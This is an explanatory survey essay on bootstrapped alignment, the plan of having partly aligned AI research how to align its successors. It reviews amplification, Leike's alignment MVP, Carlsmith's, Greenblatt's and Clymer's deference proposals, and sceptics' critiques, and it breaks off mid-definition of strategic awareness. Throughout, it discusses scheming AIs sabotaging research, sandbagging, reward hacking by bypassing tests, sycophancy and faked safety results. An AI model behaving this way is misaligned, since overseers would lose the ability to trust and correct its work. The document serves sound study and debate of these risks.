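# Bootstrapped alignment: using a partly aligned AI to solve the rest of the alignment problem

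## What it means to bootstrap alignment, and where the idea comes from

Bootstrapped alignment is a strategy for making very capable artificial intelligence safe by having earlier AI do much of the work. Developers align an AI of roughly human ability well enough that it is useful and not catastrophic, then have it research how to align a somewhat stronger system. That system then helps align its successor, and the process repeats. Developers using this strategy do not try to work out, alone and in advance, how to align a system far more intelligent than themselves. Engineers use "bootstrapping" for any process in which a small working part starts a larger one, as when a computer starts by running a short program that loads the rest.

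The idea began in a handful of papers and blog posts and has since become something like the industry's default plan. According to Transformer's 2026 article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have in effect conceded that once AI starts to improve itself, they will have to hand safety work to AI too.

### The vocabulary

Alignment concerns what an AI system tries to do, not how well it can do it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the problem for agents, which are AI systems that act to complete a task, as getting them to "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". Bootstrapping starts with a partly aligned system, which pursues its developers' aims well enough to be useful and not catastrophic, though nobody knows whether it would stay aligned if it were more capable. For example, a research model might always report its failed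 experiments. Perhaps training made it reliably honest, or perhaps it lacks the skill to hide a failure from its reviewers. Both explanations fit every test so far, but if the second is right, a more skilled successor might hide its failures.

Developers cannot simply train a strong system to be aligned, because training needs a signal, such as a label, a score or a human rating. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. But no single person can judge an economic policy or the security of a large computer network, except perhaps by waiting years for the outcome. Developers often use a short-term proxy for tasks like these, which exposes them to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for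 once someone optimises it hard enough. In the paper's example, reported user satisfaction may be a good proxy for long-term benefit to society while nobody is maximising it, but an agent that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Scalable oversight methods try to supply a better signal by letting people judge work they could not judge unaided. They usually split the work into parts small enough to check or have AIs criticise it.

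Scheming is a separate problem from Goodhart's law, which can affect a system with no hidden objective. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a scheming agent as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Gaming a badly written test does not by itself make an agent a schemer. A schemer also does not have to be biding its time in training to gain power later, as some rival definitions require. Not scheming is therefore a lower bar than being aligned, and the plan only requires the first system not to scheme.

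### One round of the loop

Bowkis and colleagues give an unusually explicit account of the plan in order to criticise it. They picture AI development as a series of agents, numbered from 0, each more capable than the last.

1. Many copies of Agent N, together with human researchers, look for techniques that would align Agent N+1.
2. They gather evidence about Agent N+1 and combine it into an overall safety assessment: an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
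3. If the estimate shows low risk, and developers have good reason to think it calibrated (so that, of all the things they call 95% likely, about 95% turn out true), they deploy Agent N+1.
4. Agent N+1 joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2, and people delegate a larger share of the research.

If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, developers assessing it also need to estimate whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. Even a system with no hidden objective could fail this part of the assessment by producing work that nobody can evaluate.

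People delegate the research to AI agents gradually. In the early rounds, agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor the outputs of other models, while people choose the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents propose new lines of research and new metrics, and increasingly write the assessments themselves. Bowkis and colleagues compare people at this stage to a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. Finally, agents take over primary responsibility for the research once they outperform people at every relevant task.

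In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts from what he calls "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. At hand-off, people let AIs take over the research, and the decisions about it, because they trust the AIs' judgement. Expert-level AI research does not require hand-off. The research could continue without pause while people read the results as they came in and stepped in only if they found a problem.

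Each agent helps produce the evidence about the next, but no agent comes before Agent 0, so people have to establish by other means that it is not scheming. If they get this wrong, Agent 0 can sabotage the research into Agent 1, and the damage may carry through to every later agent.

The plan also depends on the hope that the gap in capability between neighbouring agents stays small enough for Agent N to do the research that Agent N+1 requires. If it doesn't, the developers may see that they have found no solution, and then they can stop. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, the research can look convincing while containing serious undetected errors, so that developers deploy a misaligned Agent N+1 believing they have succeeded.

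### Amplification, the forerunner

An early version of the loop was a way of training AI, not a plan for having AI do research. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed ALBA, in which people train a weak agent, copies of that agent jointly oversee the training of a stronger one, and the cycle repeats. By 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, working at OpenAI, had developed a related training method to test, called iterated amplification.

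The method uses a human expert, H, and an AI agent in training, X. Given a hard question, H thinks of useful subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H combines the answers. X then learns to predict, on its own, the answer this team would give. At the start X answers at random, so H can handle only simple questions, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can answer simple questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns these too. The team stays a little ahead of X, so X can keep learning from it, even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one.

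OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a summary for general readers, applies this to network security. A person who cannot judge the defence of a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These tasks can be divided further until they become questions a person can answer directly, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

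Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The system learned all five almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of worked decompositions from outside, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. So the loop can improve steadily without an external score, which was not obvious beforehand. But a hand-written program stood in for H in every experiment. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, and alignment research is one of those tasks.

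Amplification and the later plans for bootstrapped alignment are both recursive. Each round of amplification produces a better training signal, while each round of bootstrapped alignment produces research that people then have to understand and decide whether to act on.

### Worley's argument

Gordon Worley named the strategy in his 2021 post *Bootstrapped Alignment*. He doubted that any of it was very original, and readers pointed to Christiano as a precedent. The post did add an argument that bootstrapping is the only option left.

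The argument starts from a strong form of Goodhart's law. To optimise is to choose on the basis of some observation, and the observation is only a stand-in for what one cares about, so optimisation always makes the two diverge eventually. Gentler procedures only slow this down, whether they use a satisficer, which settles for an option that is good enough, or a quantiliser, which picks at random from among the better options instead of taking the best. Worley concludes that any method which aligns an AI by optimising for alignment will fail under enough pressure. The methods he expects to fail include debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge; inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour; and HCH, an idealised relative of amplification in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further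 copies.

If optimisation cannot give lasting alignment, Worley sees three options. The first is not to build AI at all, which he thinks is unrealistic unless industrial civilisation collapses. The second is to build what he calls, reviving an old term, Friendly AI, which is designed to be aligned from the start, for example in a mathematically provable way, rather than nudged towards alignment by approximation. Nobody knows how to do that. The third is to use optimisation to make a weakly aligned system, keep it below the level at which Goodhart effects become catastrophic, and have it help build Friendly AI. Worley reluctantly chooses the third. He would much prefer a guarantee of alignment, but he sees no other realistic option if others are racing to build unaligned superintelligent AI.

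He also identifies a weakness in the approach: the methods that produce the helper might make it more capable than intended, and its makers probably would not notice. This worry follows from his own premises, because any test for excess capability is itself an observation of the system, and test results no longer mean the same thing once a system is past the safe limit.

Commenters questioned the endpoint. One asked how a Friendly AI could avoid relying on optimisation, given that people who keep correcting an AI's goals, or shut it down when it goes wrong, are optimising it themselves. Worley answered that the finished AI would certainly optimise, but that the process of designing it would not. He then conceded that choosing the criteria for a proof is "still technically optimization", though constrained as tightly as possible, and that Goodhart effects could return at that step. A further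 comment was that the world is probably chaotic, so a design that nobody could correct afterwards would have to be exactly right at the outset. Worley was pessimistic about this too.

The objection seriously weakens Worley's argument. In the same thread he defines optimisation as choosing one thing over another to make the world look one way rather than another, which is broad enough to cover every design process. His distinction between doomed methods and the lasting one therefore becomes a matter of degree. Using an AI helper blurs the distinction further, because people would choose among its proposed designs by how sound they looked, which is also choosing on the basis of an observation. A more modest claim still holds, that hard optimisation against an imperfect measure is dangerous, so it is better to do the hardest design work with systems that have undergone less of it. The argument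 doesn't settle whether such systems would be clever enough to help.

In *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* (2024), Worley still hopes that a relatively wise AI might help to bootstrap a safe superintelligent one, but he acknowledges that the plan still risks Goodhart effects.

### From blog post to company programme

Later versions of the plan dropped the perfectly designed endpoint and did not need to say what the last system in the series would look like. On 29 March 2022 Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, published "A minimal viable product for alignment" in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In software, a minimal viable product, or MVP, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike's alignment MVP is a system aligned and capable enough to speed up the alignment of more capable systems. He wanted one because people might be unable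 to find a full solution unaided. Carlsmith has since used the term for something more demanding, an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. A tool that only saves researchers time might meet Leike's definition but would fall far short of Carlsmith's.

OpenAI adopted the idea as a corporate goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence and 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and "iteratively align superintelligence". *AISN 14*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, explained that the first automated researcher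 could align a somewhat more capable system, which could then align an even more capable one.

The announcement gave a fairly specific plan for getting the first automated researcher right. For training, the team would use AI to help evaluate other AI, and would study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks people cannot. For validation, it would automate the search for bad behaviour and worrying internal structure. It would then deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its techniques caught the worst cases. Validation and deliberate misalignment both bear on the problem of Agent 0, because they are ways to check whether a system is scheming without relying on an earlier system's assurance.

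OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, but the research continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes work on a problem in which a weak model stands in for human supervisors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that each try to correct one known alignment failure at a time.

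There are roughly three positions on the plan. Supporters hold, as Carlsmith does in *AI for AI safety* (2025), that AI labour can help with alignment before people have made any radical progress on their own. Sceptics answer that an AI able to solve alignment would need strategic awareness, meaning a working model of its own situation, the people and institutions around it, and what it could gain or lose by different plans. They think such an AI would be dangerous before it had solved anything. Michael Dickens goes further in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), arguing that companies that plan to bootstrap are admitting they cannot solve the problem, and are proposing to meet a difficulty of unknown size with a technique nobody has ever used. A third group would rather build AI tools that help human researchers and leave the research itself to humans. On the forum LessWrong, readers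 discussing Leike's proposal in *A minimal viable product for alignment* disputed whether a model can do alignment research somewhat better than humans without containing an agent with its own aims. They also disputed whether developers will build systems too dangerous for existing methods before the helper has done much useful work. The disagreement also depends on how much alignment research AI can already do, whether people can tell good alignment research from bad, and whether alignment survives the step from one generation of AI to the next.

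## The case for giving alignment research to a partly aligned AI

### A smaller target

In 2022, Leike proposed that people aim only for an alignment MVP, and he did not mind whether people or machines found the rest of the solution. He argued that people can currently solve only a limited range of problems, and that AI widens this range. A once-and-for-all solution to alignment may be beyond what people can find alone, in which case those who insist on finding the whole solution themselves will fail.

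Such a system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster than they do and developers could run many copies at once. Leike also thought that judging an alignment idea is often easier than coming up with one, though other researchers dispute this. If he is right, people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best.

The helper would not have to be fully aligned either. It could do useful research without acting in the outside world or having access to the open internet, and it could withhold some of its knowledge as long as it sometimes told researchers something helpful. Leike thought existing training methods might be enough to build it. He had in mind reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and recursive reward modelling, in which AIs help people do the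 rating. Both depend on people being able to recognise a good alignment proposal. But if people can't do that, he pointed out, they will also struggle to adopt the right proposal when a human comes up with it.

Leike was also thinking about staffing, because alignment researchers had more projects they wanted to pursue than people to do them. If AI could do the work, money spent on computing power would produce more research. In episode 24 of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, he pictured AI taking over a team's tasks one type at a time, while people concentrated on the rest. He wanted it to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because research output could then grow tenfold, a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

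If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it almost instantly, people only have to do the remaining 1 − *p*, and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). That factor is 100 when *p* is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Even a small amount of work left to people, including checking, greatly reduces the gain. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI takes over 99% of a team's hours, but people spend one hour checking for every twenty hours of work it replaces. People then still do about 6% of the original hours, and output rises about 17-fold instead of 100-fold.

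Leike acknowledged a serious drawback, which is that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment. People doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same tasks as ordinary machine learning researchers, so an AI that can do the first kind of research can probably do the second. He replied that machine learning research will probably become automated anyway, as soon as models are capable enough, so work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace. This is a fair answer to the objection that the project makes matters worse, but it gives no reason to think that alignment will keep up.

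In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he had moved to Anthropic, Leike restated the goal as a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they "trust more than ourselves to do this research well". Early in 2025 he had been getting nervous because developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests or lied. By the end of the year he was more optimistic than ever, because fairly simple changes to training had worked and Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third judges the transcript, had found newer models much better aligned. He called this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. His case for the plan is that people will still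 be able to do this with a human-level automated researcher, since it would be working in its overseers' own field.

Leike's team made little progress in 2025 on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. He counts alignment research among them, but he thinks developers can work around much of this difficulty. Several areas of alignment research already have a numerical measure of progress. An AI with poor research taste could try many things, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments until people were confident in the results.

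The two versions of the argument don't quite fit together. In 2022, Leike wanted AI help because people might not be able to find the solution on their own. In 2026, he reasons that if people could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. If the 2022 worry is correct, that reasoning doesn't help, and the plan has to rely on the loop, with the first AI helpers solving only the next step.

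### Why people cannot simply wait for the helper

Christiano, whose amplification scheme was a forerunner of the plan, supported Leike in the discussion of the 2022 post. He called weak AI systems that help with alignment a significant part of his own optimism, and a major reason why his work might not matter in the long run. But he gave four reasons for people to do alignment research in advance:

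- AI may be better at causing trouble than at alignment, and so become catastrophically risky before it has solved anything. He thought it more realistic that AI would lag at some parts of the research, so that human work on those parts would still count even when AI was doing most of the rest.
- People may find it very hard to oversee the work, because it is hard to tell what counts as progress. The better they are at alignment themselves, the better they know what to look for and what to train for.
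- Some research may have to happen in sequence. If so, nobody can scale it up suddenly at the end, and early work makes larger investments possible later.
- Alignment may have no solution. People who learn this early can respond better, for example by avoiding the dangerous kinds of AI altogether.

Christiano concluded that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems is about as important as doing the research by hand. He thought the best argument for doing it by hand might be that this is a great way to learn how to automate it. This qualifies Leike's earlier point that his approach doesn't require people to have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment, because on Christiano's view the quality of the AI's work depends partly on how much progress its supervisors have made.

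### Why the labour has to come quickly

In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith called safe automation "basically the key question for solving alignment". He describes one feedback loop in which AI labour makes AI more capable, and another in which it makes people better able to handle capable AI safely. He argues that if the first loop accelerates sharply while safety work still depends on scarce and slow human researchers, they will run out of time unless the problem turns out to need very little work. Carlsmith wants as much restraint as possible, but he doubts that the world will manage a sustained global pause.

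His second argument compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could do all the research themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP in his demanding sense, one that matches top experts at all of the research, and then continue with its help. An aligned superintelligence would itself be an alignment MVP, so building an MVP cannot be harder than building the superintelligence. So if people could complete the first route, they could also complete the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because people may be able to build the MVP but not the superintelligence without help.

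That shows only that the second route is possible whenever the first is, not that it is quicker. Carlsmith admits that building an AI first is inefficient for some jobs, such as folding your own laundry. It makes sense when the job is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than doing the job. People who reject the plan mostly dispute the last condition. They suspect that safely automating expert-level research already involves nearly all of the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. Carlsmith is sceptical, because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring many problems of their own.

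He also answers the jibe that developers want AI to do their alignment homework for them. People rarely complain about AI doing cancer research or coding, and they take it for granted that developers will reach superintelligence by automating more and more capabilities work. He sees no reason in principle to treat alignment differently, though he thinks parts of it are unusually hard to delegate.

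### How the plan could fail

Carlsmith sorts the possible failures by whether developers ever get an alignment MVP. If they do, expert-level research might still be inadequate no matter how much of it is done, even if the researchers build more capable successors. In that case, he would either give up on superintelligence or look to enhanced human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers. The research might also be adequate in principle, but developers might have too little time for it or give it too little computing power, staff and attention.

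If developers never get an AI that does top-level alignment research for them, the lasting reason is unlikely to be that AIs lack the ability. He expects that an AI capable of taking control away from people would also be capable of this research, and a rogue AI would eventually have to solve a version of the alignment problem for itself. So somebody will probably have capable enough AIs for at least some period before any catastrophe. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how long that period would last, and a plan that needs months or years of research would achieve little if the period lasted only a week.

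The remaining failures are cases where AIs could do the research, but people fail to get it from them safely. Some of these don't involve scheming. The AI might tailor its work to its graders' biases, which Carlsmith calls sycophancy. It might also engage in what researchers call reward hacking, which means cheating the grading procedure, as when a program bypasses the tests it is supposed to pass. Or people might not understand the output.

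People can judge work by examining it or by examining how it came about. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob isn't clever enough to have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Human researchers have a lot of evidence about how their colleagues' work came about, without noticing it, because they generally know that a colleague is trying to do good work. This weakens Leike's point that unreliable judgement would undermine human proposals too, since people know more about how a human's proposal came about than an AI's.

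People can get similar evidence about AIs by studying how an AI's behaviour carries over from work they can grade to work they can't. Carlsmith imagines people who can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three. They train an AI on level one, see whether it does honest, competent work on level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. Clymer's plan in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* explicitly relies on agents generalising in this way, from easy-to-grade tasks to hard-to-grade ones. People can also try to examine an AI's reasoning and motives from the inside.

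Scheming would undermine this evidence. A schemer can behave well on levels one and two because it knows people are watching. It can hide sabotage for far longer than a flatterer would bother to, and it can sandbag, withholding good research it could have done. In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that current models were scheming, and he expected that the first AIs able to do expert research might closely resemble them if they arrived soon. He also doubted that the work requires the traits of a schemer. A field may have a long-term goal without each AI in it having one, and an AI running experiments on a network's internals may not need to know much about the wider world. Critics argue that any AI capable enough to help would already be dangerous.

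One commenter on the essay argued that if each AI performs only limited tasks with short-term targets, then none of them does every cognitive task in alignment research, because one such task is making sure that all the pieces add up to a workable plan. If people have to do that part, developers can't quickly turn large amounts of computing power into large amounts of research, which was the point of having an alignment MVP. The commenter worried that the argument was unintentionally obscuring which work happens before the MVP exists and which happens after. This is a good objection to combining Carlsmith's most demanding definition with his most reassuring account of the AI's motives. It is a weaker objection to a gradual version, in which limited AIs do the experiments while people still do the planning, though the research can then go only as fast as people can plan it.

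Carlsmith, Greenblatt and Clymer also consider getting useful work out of untrusted AIs, mainly as a stopgap or a second line of defence.

The remaining failures are practical. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. AIs also tend to do well at tasks that somebody has worked to make them good at, and developers may not do that work for alignment. Carlsmith's answer is simply that developers have to make the investment and the time.

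### Experiments first, philosophy later

Carlsmith thinks alignment research contains at least two kinds of work, and that people can judge one much better than the other. His suggestion that developers first automate the kind that is easier to judge is the most useful part of his analysis for anyone trying to carry out the plan.

Empirical alignment research consists mainly of experiments on AI models. For example, researchers train a model on insecure code and find that it becomes misaligned in other ways, or they punish a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning and find that it keeps cheating but hides the intentions. Somebody has to judge whether the experiment was well designed and how to interpret the result, which can't be done from a score alone. But biologists and physicists face the same questions and have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith thinks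 alignment researchers are better placed than most experimental scientists because they can inspect and alter almost everything about a model and run their experiments at computer speed. Automated researchers have begun to get results on this kind of problem, including a method that Anthropic reports outperforms ideas from experienced researchers.

Conceptual alignment research includes theories of agency, accounts of how a future system might become dangerous, overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can yet test. It counts as conceptual because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing, with no mathematics or predictions they can check, and nothing then reveals whether they were right. Philosophy and futurism work like this too, and disagreements in those fields tend to last. Carlsmith would not count Einstein's work on relativity as conceptual in this sense, though it was a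 great conceptual advance, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual work. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP will mostly need a lot more of the experimental work people already do, rather than major conceptual advances. He thinks this isn't circular, since people could build an AI that automates physics research without first making much progress in physics.

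Once AIs can do experimental work at expert level, he would set many of them to improving the methods for judging everything else. Some of his proposed experiments are quite concrete:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Then see whether physicists who know little string theory can use the AI, together with some oversight method, to reproduce those results.
- Write philosophical arguments that contain subtle mistakes, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI assistance helps them to do better.
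- Train an AI on data from before a certain date and have it forecast events that have since happened.
- Build a simple simulated civilisation, ask AIs to predict its future, and run it forward to see who was right.

The same workforce could map how models behave across huge numbers of situations and work on tools for reading their internal reasoning. Even if this work didn't produce an MVP, it might produce evidence of danger clear enough to persuade people to slow down.

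The order of work is sensible, and it makes the plan a much smaller leap than asking an AI to solve alignment. The plan is weakest where it moves from experimental subjects to conceptual ones. Every experiment in the list works because somebody knows the answer, and an oversight method that helps a physicist with string theory might not help anyone judge an argument about how a superintelligence would reason. Carlsmith concedes that such tests are harder to run in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, and suggests using narrower philosophical questions, where philosophers broadly agree about what counts as a good argument. He also accepts that even the case for trusting the first MVP is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into a single estimate of risk.

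### Letting AIs take over

The loop eventually leads to what Carlsmith calls hand-off and Greenblatt calls deference. Clymer, an AI safety researcher who says his goal is to put himself out of a job, expects this to happen gradually. He imagines agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day while a person still approves each deployment. By then the approval is a formality, and if the agents were faking their safety results, nobody would know. Clymer says a developer has passed the buck to AIs once they do most of its internal research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety, even if humans are still formally in charge.

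He describes three ways to use a partly aligned AI. A developer could give one system the whole job of producing a safe superintelligence. It could ask the system only to build a more capable successor that people can trust, which would then take over the work. Or it could ask the system for advice on whether to trust the system itself. He would combine all three, partly because an adviser might be honest and good at forecasting while its users didn't know which questions it should consider.

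In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt describes a wider job for the AIs. They would do virtually all the work of developing their successors. They would also handle outside threats, such as a rival's misaligned AI or an engineered pathogen, and decide when to advance capabilities and when to hold back. People would keep the right to correct or shut down the AIs, and would still decide long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt calls an AI that accepts such correction corrigible.

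Besides being skilled at machine learning, the AIs have to do good conceptual research, anticipate safety problems, and make sound strategic choices in areas where feedback is poor or absent. They have to apply those skills faithfully to tasks that nobody can check, and keep doing so through the equivalent of a decade or two of human work without drifting into delusion. Greenblatt suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts in ability and judgement, and behave about as acceptably as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. If the AIs fall short in one area, such as strategy, people can keep doing that work for a while.

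Greenblatt mostly rejects the objection that matching top experts is not good enough because those experts disagree sharply about AI risk. He thinks AIs with the judgement of any of several thoughtful people who disagree a great deal with one another would probably be good enough, though poor judgement might make the work several times slower. A plan that relied on human researchers would face the same disagreements.

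The first AIs don't have to be perfect, because they can work on their own flaws. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that each generation makes the next more aligned, wise and competent. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers, he tentatively puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at more than 90%. This estimate is a judgement with no experiment behind it, and it leaves out the hardest part, since for most of the essay he assumes that others have already dealt with scheming.

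Clymer similarly compares alignment to a ball resting in a bowl. Each new generation of AI nudges the ball, and it rolls back to the middle if the nudges are small and the AIs have time to find and repair what has gone wrong. He admits he doesn't know whether alignment behaves like this. He also warns against using identical copies, because a single persuasive idea could spread through them all and change their values without any of them noticing. So he wants AIs that go wrong in different circumstances. Since the easiest way to get a million researchers is to copy one, this qualifies one of the advantages Leike originally saw in the approach.

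Clymer would defer to AIs if that were safer than keeping people in charge, even if it weren't safe in absolute terms. People make mistakes, leak secrets and may collude with a misaligned AI. He would hand over once the AIs were both more trustworthy than the people they replaced and more capable at everything relevant to the job. Capability is fairly easy to test. A developer could remove a year of safety research from the training data and see whether the AIs rediscover it faster than people did. To trust the AIs, the developer needs good reason to believe that their good behaviour isn't faked and will last until the job is done.

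Clymer's standard is a reasonable way to choose between two options at a given moment. But it can be met even in a very dangerous situation, if rushed and overwhelmed people would do even worse. Clymer acknowledges that he is not assessing the absolute risk.

### Why defer to the least capable system that will do

Both writers think developers should defer to AI early, before it reaches superintelligence, and much of the optimism about the plan depends on this. People can test an AI of roughly expert ability more easily than a superintelligence because they can understand more of what it does. It is also less likely to be able to keep up a deception or seize control. And it only has to be good enough to improve on its starting position, whereas a superintelligence built directly would have to be right the first time.

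A less capable AI would still work quickly. Greenblatt suggests that AIs about as able as top experts might run more than thirty times faster than people. Clymer assumes a tenfold speed and calculates that six months of AI research would amount to about five years of human work. Waiting for a more capable system would gain little. If people need several months to establish that deferring to the AIs is safe, that human work is the bottleneck, and it hardly matters whether the AIs afterwards work 20 or 500 times faster. The AIs can also decide later to defer to something more capable, after studying the question for longer than people could.

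Greenblatt and Clymer claim that people can more often catch and correct a failure in a weaker AI, and that a research helper can get by with less than perfect values. In a LessWrong exchange about whether barely sufficient AIs are easier to align, a critic answered that nobody knows how to engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or strong, so the fundamental problem is the same for both. The critic is right that no such method exists, but Greenblatt and Clymer don't claim that one does. Their claim is credible as long as an AI barely sufficient for alignment research really is weak.

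Greenblatt himself sees a way that the safe, modest system the plan calls for might never exist, or might exist only briefly. New research offers little data to learn from, so the work might require AIs that learn from a few examples as efficiently as top experts do. Such AIs could also train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman at most things. He guesses that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

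He thinks deferring in a hurry carries huge risks, and he would much rather have more time. But he defends it as probably the best option for developers who can't get more time.

### What the plan needs

Taken together, these arguments depend on the following conditions.

1. Research by AIs of roughly expert ability has to be enough to align something more capable than themselves. Carlsmith allows that no amount of it may be.
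2. AIs have to become able to do the research before anyone builds systems too dangerous for existing methods, and early enough to use the interval. A reader of Leike's 2022 post suggested that the helpers would need to contribute about as much progress as the whole field had made up to then.
3. The first helper must not be scheming, and people need good evidence of this that doesn't rest on the helper's own word.
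4. The helper has to apply its full ability to work that nobody can grade, including conceptual research and strategy. Where it falls short, people have to fill in without slowing everything to their own pace.
5. People have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad, with AI assistance if necessary, at least until they have sound reasons to trust the researcher. Good conduct on tasks they can grade has to carry over to tasks they can't.
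6. Each generation has to leave the next at least as well aligned, and wise enough to continue. Mistakes must not build up from one to the next, or spread through many copies at once.
7. The extra work has to fit into the time available. Greenblatt calls the effort needed to keep deference safe, relative to the effort spent on capabilities, a tax, and thinks it could be negligible or could be ten times the cost of the capabilities work.
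8. Developers have to spend computing power, staff and attention on alignment while the same AIs could be speeding up their products, and they have to stop when the evidence tells them that one of the other conditions has failed.

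## The case that an AI able to solve alignment is already dangerous

The plan works only if someone builds an AI that can do serious alignment research before anyone builds one too dangerous for existing methods to handle. Sceptics doubt that the two will arrive in that order. Some think whatever makes an AI able to solve alignment also makes it dangerous. Others distrust any scheme in which one poorly understood system is meant to control another.

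### Godzilla strategies

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth compared such schemes to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Japan. He borrowed the image from the computer scientist James Mickens, who had used it to mock using unreliable software to correct unreliable hardware. Wentworth's "Godzilla strategies" include having one AI oversee another, having two AIs debate, and having a somewhat aligned AI help design the next one.

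His objection applied even if no one could name a particular failure. Researchers usually test a plan by listing the ways it could go wrong and finding an answer to each, and he worried that this makes a plan look viable once every listed problem has an answer. Suppose the mayor of Tokyo hears a long, clever proposal for managing the two monsters and can't think of a problem it leaves out. The mayor should still say no, because the plan fails if anything goes wrong, and in a situation this unfamiliar, something nobody listed will go wrong.

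Several commenters pointed out that Mickens's joke is false in computing. Software often corrects hardware faults, for example by storing three copies of every file and recovering the correct contents when one copy is corrupt. Wentworth replied that this works because engineers have an exact theory of errors, with codes that provably detect two wrong bits and correct one. He would be much more optimistic about AIs overseeing AIs if alignment had a theory that solid. Another commenter defended him by arguing that reliability engineering mostly assumes parts fail randomly and independently, so that many rarely fail together. Copies of a single AI would share their flaws, and if they were scheming they could choose to fail at the same moment.

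One exchange came close to the bootstrapping plan. A commenter suggested starting with an ordinary Tokyo policeman, whom people understand, who would help create a slightly more powerful policeman, and so on. If the next step would produce a Godzilla, the last trustworthy policeman could warn people, and they could stop. Wentworth answered that a hundred creatures, each trying to restrain the next, make it more certain that something will go wrong. The commenter wanted many interlocking chains so that one corrupt officer wouldn't matter, but this again assumes that the officers don't all go bad together.

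Another reply, which its writer called very likely wrong, conceded that relying on a human-level helper is a fragile plan. It fails if any of the human-level AIs is misaligned, or if the later climb to superintelligence goes wrong, perhaps for a reason nobody foresaw. The writer still thought that aligning a human-level AI looks much easier than aligning one of arbitrary intelligence. Researchers could also experiment on such an AI, which would be far closer to the system they eventually have to align than anything they have now. If its intentions really were good, it would be like an uploaded human researcher, and so less like Godzilla than like a Jaeger, one of the giant robots that people pilot against monsters in the film *Pacific Rim*.

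Wentworth is right that failing to find a flaw in a plan is weak evidence that the plan is sound. But his analogy assumes the point in dispute by making the helper a monster from the start. Sceptics need a separate reason to think that a useful helper would be dangerous, and they usually cite strategic awareness.

### What strategic awareness is

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to pin down which AI systems might seek power over people. He picked out systems that combine three properties:

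- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: the models it plans with are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and the real world.

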